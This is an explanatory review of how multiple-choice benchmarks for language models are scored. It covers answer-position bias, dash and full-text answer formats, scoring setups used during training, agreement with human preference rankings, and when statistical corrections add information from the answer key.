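Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test called NonsenseQA to find out how well models score on questions that have no real answers. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of 5 to 20 random words with four options of one to six random words each, one of which is randomly labelled correct. The prompt also contains five solved examples of the same kind. In the main experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position, such as C, in every example and test question.

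Many models picked up this pattern. The middle column shows their average accuracy over the four possible places when they answered with a letter:

| Model | Letters | Dashes and full text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

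Some models, such as gpt-oss-20b, mentioned the pattern in the solved examples' answers in their reasoning, whereas Qwen3-8B used it without mentioning it. Following the pattern is a sensible way to answer a meaningless question, so the 95% is not a fault in the model. But when the examples give the answers away, a model can get a very high score without any knowledge.

The paper also reports accuracy of about 25% with the right answers in their original random positions. But the column of its detailed results labelled as the original order lists figures from 34% to 99%. The averages beside that column are correct only if the table covers four runs, one for each answer position, so the column is probably one of those runs, mislabelled.

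Nowak and colleagues propose putting a dash in front of every option instead of a letter and having the model write out the full text of its choice. A small embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then finds the option closest to the tested model's answer. The method needs no probabilities, so it also works with closed models, and in their test it added about 3% to the running time. Full-text answers reduced the bias more than dashes did, and the two together worked best. But gpt-oss-20b still scored more than twice the chance level, as the right-hand column shows.

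They then tried the format on five real benchmarks with 13 models of roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters. INCLUDE is a set of exam questions, here in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The table gives accuracies averaged over the 13 models. "All orders" includes the original order and one run for each position the right answer can take. The last column is the variance in accuracy across those runs with dashes, divided by the variance with letters. A figure below 1 means that accuracy varied less with dashes.

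| Benchmark | Original order, letters | Original order, dashes | All orders, letters | All orders, dashes | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.5% | 74.0% | 79.3% | 74.7% | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE | 64.1% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 64.3% | 0.23 |
| ARC | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 38.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 46.0% | 0.99 |

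On CommonsenseQA, labelling the options with dashes instead of letters seems to lower scores by 4.6 points on average over all orders, but it doesn't lower them in the original order. With letters, the models gained from solved examples whose answers were in the same position as the test answers. Nemotron-3-Nano, for example, scored 63.9% in the original order and up to 94.4% when the example and test answers were moved to the same position. With dashes, its scores stayed between 72.7% and 75.2%. The lower average, with dashes, is therefore more believable.

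The results on harder tests are less favourable. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, the new format didn't make accuracy steadier on average, and it lowered accuracy in the original order by 2.5 points. Some of that loss may come from the procedure itself, because models have to copy a long option exactly and the embedding model has to tell similar options apart. Gpt-oss-20b lost 12 points over all orders, and it's hard to see why removing a letter bias alone would cause that.

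Nowak and colleagues also checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models more similarly under the new format. GPQA's rankings agreed more with those of ARC and CommonsenseQA, which they took as a sign that the scores now reflect reasoning. INCLUDE's rankings agreed less with those of the English tests, and they attributed this to a real difference between languages that the old format had hidden. Either interpretation may be right, but the check is weak evidence for the method because they counted both higher and lower agreement in its favour.

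### Scores that rank models usefully during training

Developers often need scores for practical decisions, such as which collection of texts to train a large model on. They train a small model on each collection and compare the results. Qian and colleagues studied which scoring setups are useful for this. They used 26 existing models of 2 billion parameters, which differed only in their training texts, and scored 11 checkpoints of each on tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish.

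They judged each setup by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity.** Scores should rise as training goes on. The measure is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- **Non-randomness.** The best final score should be far above chance, compared with how much scores jump about between the last five checkpoints.
- **Ranking consistency.** The order of the models at one checkpoint should resemble the order at the next.

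To compare two options, such as letters and answer texts, they paired setups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better on these criteria. The table gives these win rates, along with those for three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Option | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-text scoring | 76% | 61% |
| Letter scoring | 20% | 38% |
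| Measuring the probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Measuring accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Small models have mostly not learned the letter format yet, so a developer learns little about them from letter scores. The gap narrows for larger models, which did better on the Norwegian tasks with a mixed format that lists the options without letters and scores their full texts.

Normalisation mattered less. For the small models, dividing an answer's score by its number of characters had a win rate of 55%. PMI, which subtracts the score an answer gets without the question, separated small models from chance better than the alternatives (a 66% win rate), but its scores rose much less steadily during training (an 18% win rate). For the larger models, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17%. A normalisation chosen using small models may therefore work poorly for larger ones.

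The paper's most striking example compares two complete setups on six Norwegian models. At the end of training, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. This means that the setups disagreed about which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web texts, came first under one setup and last under the other.

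This doesn't show that normalisation or letters alone can turn a ranking upside down, because the setups differed in five ways at once:

| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Answer texts | Letters |
| Normalisation | None | By character |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the right answer |
| Putting tasks on one scale | Distance above chance | Distance from the average, in standard deviations |
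| Averaging | Over groups of tasks | Over all tasks |

One combination in setup B is suspect because it uses the probability of the right letter without comparing it with those of the other letters. A model that gives each of four letters a probability of 0.24 scores higher than one that gives each of them 0.10, although neither favors the right answer. The first is only better at predicting that a letter comes next. This may be why some models rose under setup B, though the comparison can't confirm it.

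The criteria have a similar weakness. A score for grammatical Norwegian would probably rise steadily, beat chance and rank models consistently, but be useless as a measure of science knowledge. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best setup, and that a setup can do well on all three criteria while measuring something narrow.

They also show how a setup can inflate a criterion. When a task has several prompts, reporting the best prompt's score instead of the average improved non-randomness in 80% of comparisons, but the highest of several noisy scores is above their average even for a model that is guessing. At the first checkpoint, after only 2 billion tokens, taking the best prompt added 3.0 points of accuracy.

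### Agreement with human preferences

A stricter test is to compare corrected scores with a ranking that played no part in the correction. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, did this with Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to open-ended requests. They collected the option probabilities of 189 models on 31,554 questions and fitted a statistical model of how each language model answers. Leaving aside guessing, the score of option *k* is

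$$u_k = s\,(a_k\theta + c_k + \delta_k)$$

Here θ is the language model's ability, $c_k$ is the option's general appeal, and $a_k$ describes how that appeal changes with ability. A wrong option that only weak models tend to choose has a low $a_k$. The other two terms are corrections from earlier sections. The sharpness *s* works like temperature scaling, and $\delta_k$ is an offset for the model's preference for a position. Another term shifts the answer towards a fixed pattern of guesses when a question is too hard for the model.

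For the 48 models that also appeared on Arena, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.920 for the fitted abilities and 0.866 for plain accuracy. Without the terms for sharpness, position and guessing, the correlation for the fitted abilities was 0.766. Using all the option probabilities therefore matched the human ranking better than plain accuracy did only when the method included those terms.

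This is some of the best evidence that a correction can improve a measure, because nobody fitted the correction to the Arena results. Fei, Zhang and colleagues don't report the Arena correlation with only one term removed, so we can't tell which terms helped. When they predicted held-out answers, removing any single term made very little difference. Arena measures what people like in an answer, including its style, so close agreement with it isn't the same as measuring knowledge. The gap of 0.054 is also not very precise, because it is based on only 48 models.

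### Letter probabilities and written answers

If a score is supposed to stand for what a model would answer, the evaluator can simply check. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six chat models MMLU questions and told them to give only a single letter. They recorded the most probable letter at the start of the reply, then let the model write its reply and had a trained classifier find the answer in it. These are the results for five of the models:

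| Model | Questions where the two differ | Accuracy by letter probability | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Two scoring methods can give similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. Mixtral's two scores are only 0.4 points apart, but on one question in eleven the model wrote a different answer from the one its letter probabilities indicated. Comparing answers question by question is therefore a better check than comparing totals.

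Many of the disagreements arise because the reply doesn't begin with the answer. If a model starts with "Sure", the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point are tiny, and their order may mean little. A solved example in the prompt can also distort these probabilities. On opinion questions, when the example ended with the answer C, Llama 2 70B's letter probabilities favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

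*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' written answers with their letter scores before and after PriDe, a debiasing method that estimates a model's letter preference from reordered questions and corrects for it. For Mistral 7B, whose letters and written answers mostly agreed, PriDe reduced the bias and improved accuracy. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, whose letters and written answers disagreed on more than half the questions, the written answers were less biased than even the corrected letter scores. Gemma's accuracy was 50.8% in its written answers and 30.2% by uncorrected letter probability, and PriDe closed little of that gap.

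PriDe can't work if the model is about to write "Sure" or repeat the word "Answer:", because the letter probabilities then hardly reflect its choice. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities one or two tokens later, where these models usually put the letter. This made the results only slightly steadier.

A more direct remedy than subtraction is to change what the model is asked to predict by writing the first words of its reply, so that a letter naturally comes next. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that this brought letter scores closer to the models' free-form answers on OpenBookQA, Social IQa and SciQ.

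Written answers are also an imperfect standard. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written score there was zero. That result is accurate for a user, but the letter probabilities may be more informative for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can tell right from wrong in those scenarios. The models in both studies are also old. Disagreement fell steeply with size within the Llama 2 family, and current models follow format instructions much better, so the figures in the table are probably too high for them.

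### With and without the options

The method furthest from letter scoring asks the question without options and has another model compare the written answer with the correct one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues for this method. It found that models could often answer questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone, without seeing the question, and that answer matching agreed better with human grading than multiple-choice results did. The rankings of several models also changed significantly. Correcting option scores cannot completely remove the difference between the two methods, because picking an answer from a list and producing one are different tasks.

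But some questions can't be answered without seeing the options, such as Borchmann's example about which item has the greatest mass. Showing the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 48% to 89%, a gain of 41 points, compared with 29 points on ARC Challenge.

GPT-4o classified 31% of ARC Challenge questions as dependent on their options. If the model got a quarter of these right by luck when the options were hidden, they could account for at most 23 points of the 29-point gain, and the rest must come from questions that make sense on their own. Seeing the options may remind the model of an answer it knows, show it the expected wording, or let it rule out options that look wrong for superficial reasons. The first two are good reasons to show the options, but the third is the shortcut that answer matching avoids.

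Borchmann still recommends showing models the answer options for most tests, partly because people see them too, and comparing scores is unfair otherwise. On OpenBookQA, models looked about 40 points worse than people when the options were hidden. When they were shown, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 96%, compared with 92% for people.

Hidden differences in format also distort comparisons between models. Developers rarely say which format they used, so Borchmann ran the models in both and checked which result matched the published one. These are scores on ARC Challenge:

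| Model | Published | Options hidden | Options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 47.3% | 86.6% |

Llama's published score rose by 35.5 points from one version to the next. When both versions were tested in the same format, the gain was only 6.8 or 11.7 points, depending on the format. Qwen 14B's published score is 13 points above Gemma 2 27B's, but Gemma scored higher in both formats.

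An evaluator can avoid such mistakes by scoring every model both ways. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) does this for small models stored at reduced precision, scoring the answer texts under three normalisation rules and the letters in two orders. It also includes ordinary science questions as a control.

### When a correction adds information

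Some corrections raise a score by adding facts that the model didn't have, most obviously facts from the answer key. In the guessing example, suppose the evaluator knows that A is the right answer to 40% of the questions the model can't answer, and uses Bayes' rule to build this into the correction. The corrected choice on those questions is then always A, and the score rises from 70% to 76%. This is the right correction for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but it makes the score a worse measure of what the model knows about the subject, because the extra six points come from the key.

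Knowing that the answer key is balanced can by itself raise a test score. Suppose a test has 100 questions, with each of four letters correct 25 times, and a model can answer 60 without guessing, including all 25 whose answer is A. It could use the balance to rule out A for the other 40 and guess among three letters instead of four, which would raise its expected score from 70% to about 73%. A correction that pushes a model's answers towards an even split across the letters uses the same fact, though less efficiently.

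Fitting a correction to labelled questions can raise scores further, because the correction may learn the task as well as the model's biases. Choosing the settings that score best can also raise scores. Suppose an evaluator tries ten useless corrections on a test of 1,000 questions. Each turns about 25 wrong answers into right ones and about 25 right answers into wrong ones, so its net effect is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the ten corrections change different answers, the best will appear to add about 1.1 points on average. Many reported gains from corrections are not much larger.

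Two controls help to expose this. The first replaces the correction with something simpler that uses no information about the individual question, as in the POPE studies, where a constant replaced a contrast between images. The second runs the whole procedure, including any fitting or choice of settings, on questions with a random answer key, such as NonsenseQA. With four options, any score reliably above 25% must then come from the prompt, the correction or the evaluator.

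### The case for correcting every model

There is still a good argument for removing known format effects. Suppose two models each know 60% of the answers, and one guesses A on the rest while the other guesses D. If 40% of the unknown answers are A and 20% are D, the first model scores 76% and the second 68%. Spreading the guesses evenly over the four options gives both 70%. The correction removes a difference in scores between models that know the same amount.

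Uncorrected scores also depend on choices that favour some models, whatever the format. Letter scoring considers only the option letters, and answer-text scoring needs some rule for length. A correction is no more arbitrary than these choices if the evaluator chooses it for a stated reason, fixes it before looking at the results and applies it to every model.

Equal treatment means estimating each model's offsets in the same way from the same kind of data. The offsets themselves will differ between a model that favours A and one that favours D. Equal treatment also means correcting every model in a table, which O'Brien and Lewis didn't do in their HellaSwag comparison.

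However, treating models alike can make a comparison fair without making the test a good measure. For example, if an evaluator hides the options from every model, none of them can tell which option is heaviest. Similarly, a contrast that happens to favour human-written endings may raise every model's score without measuring common sense any better.

The purpose of the test also matters. If a developer wants to know whether a model has learned that the Earth's core is iron, a preference for option A is a nuisance, and removing it gives a better answer. But if a company plans to have the same model sort documents by choosing from a lettered list, the preference will cause real mistakes. Unless the company also runs the correction in its product, the uncorrected score is the one that predicts those mistakes.
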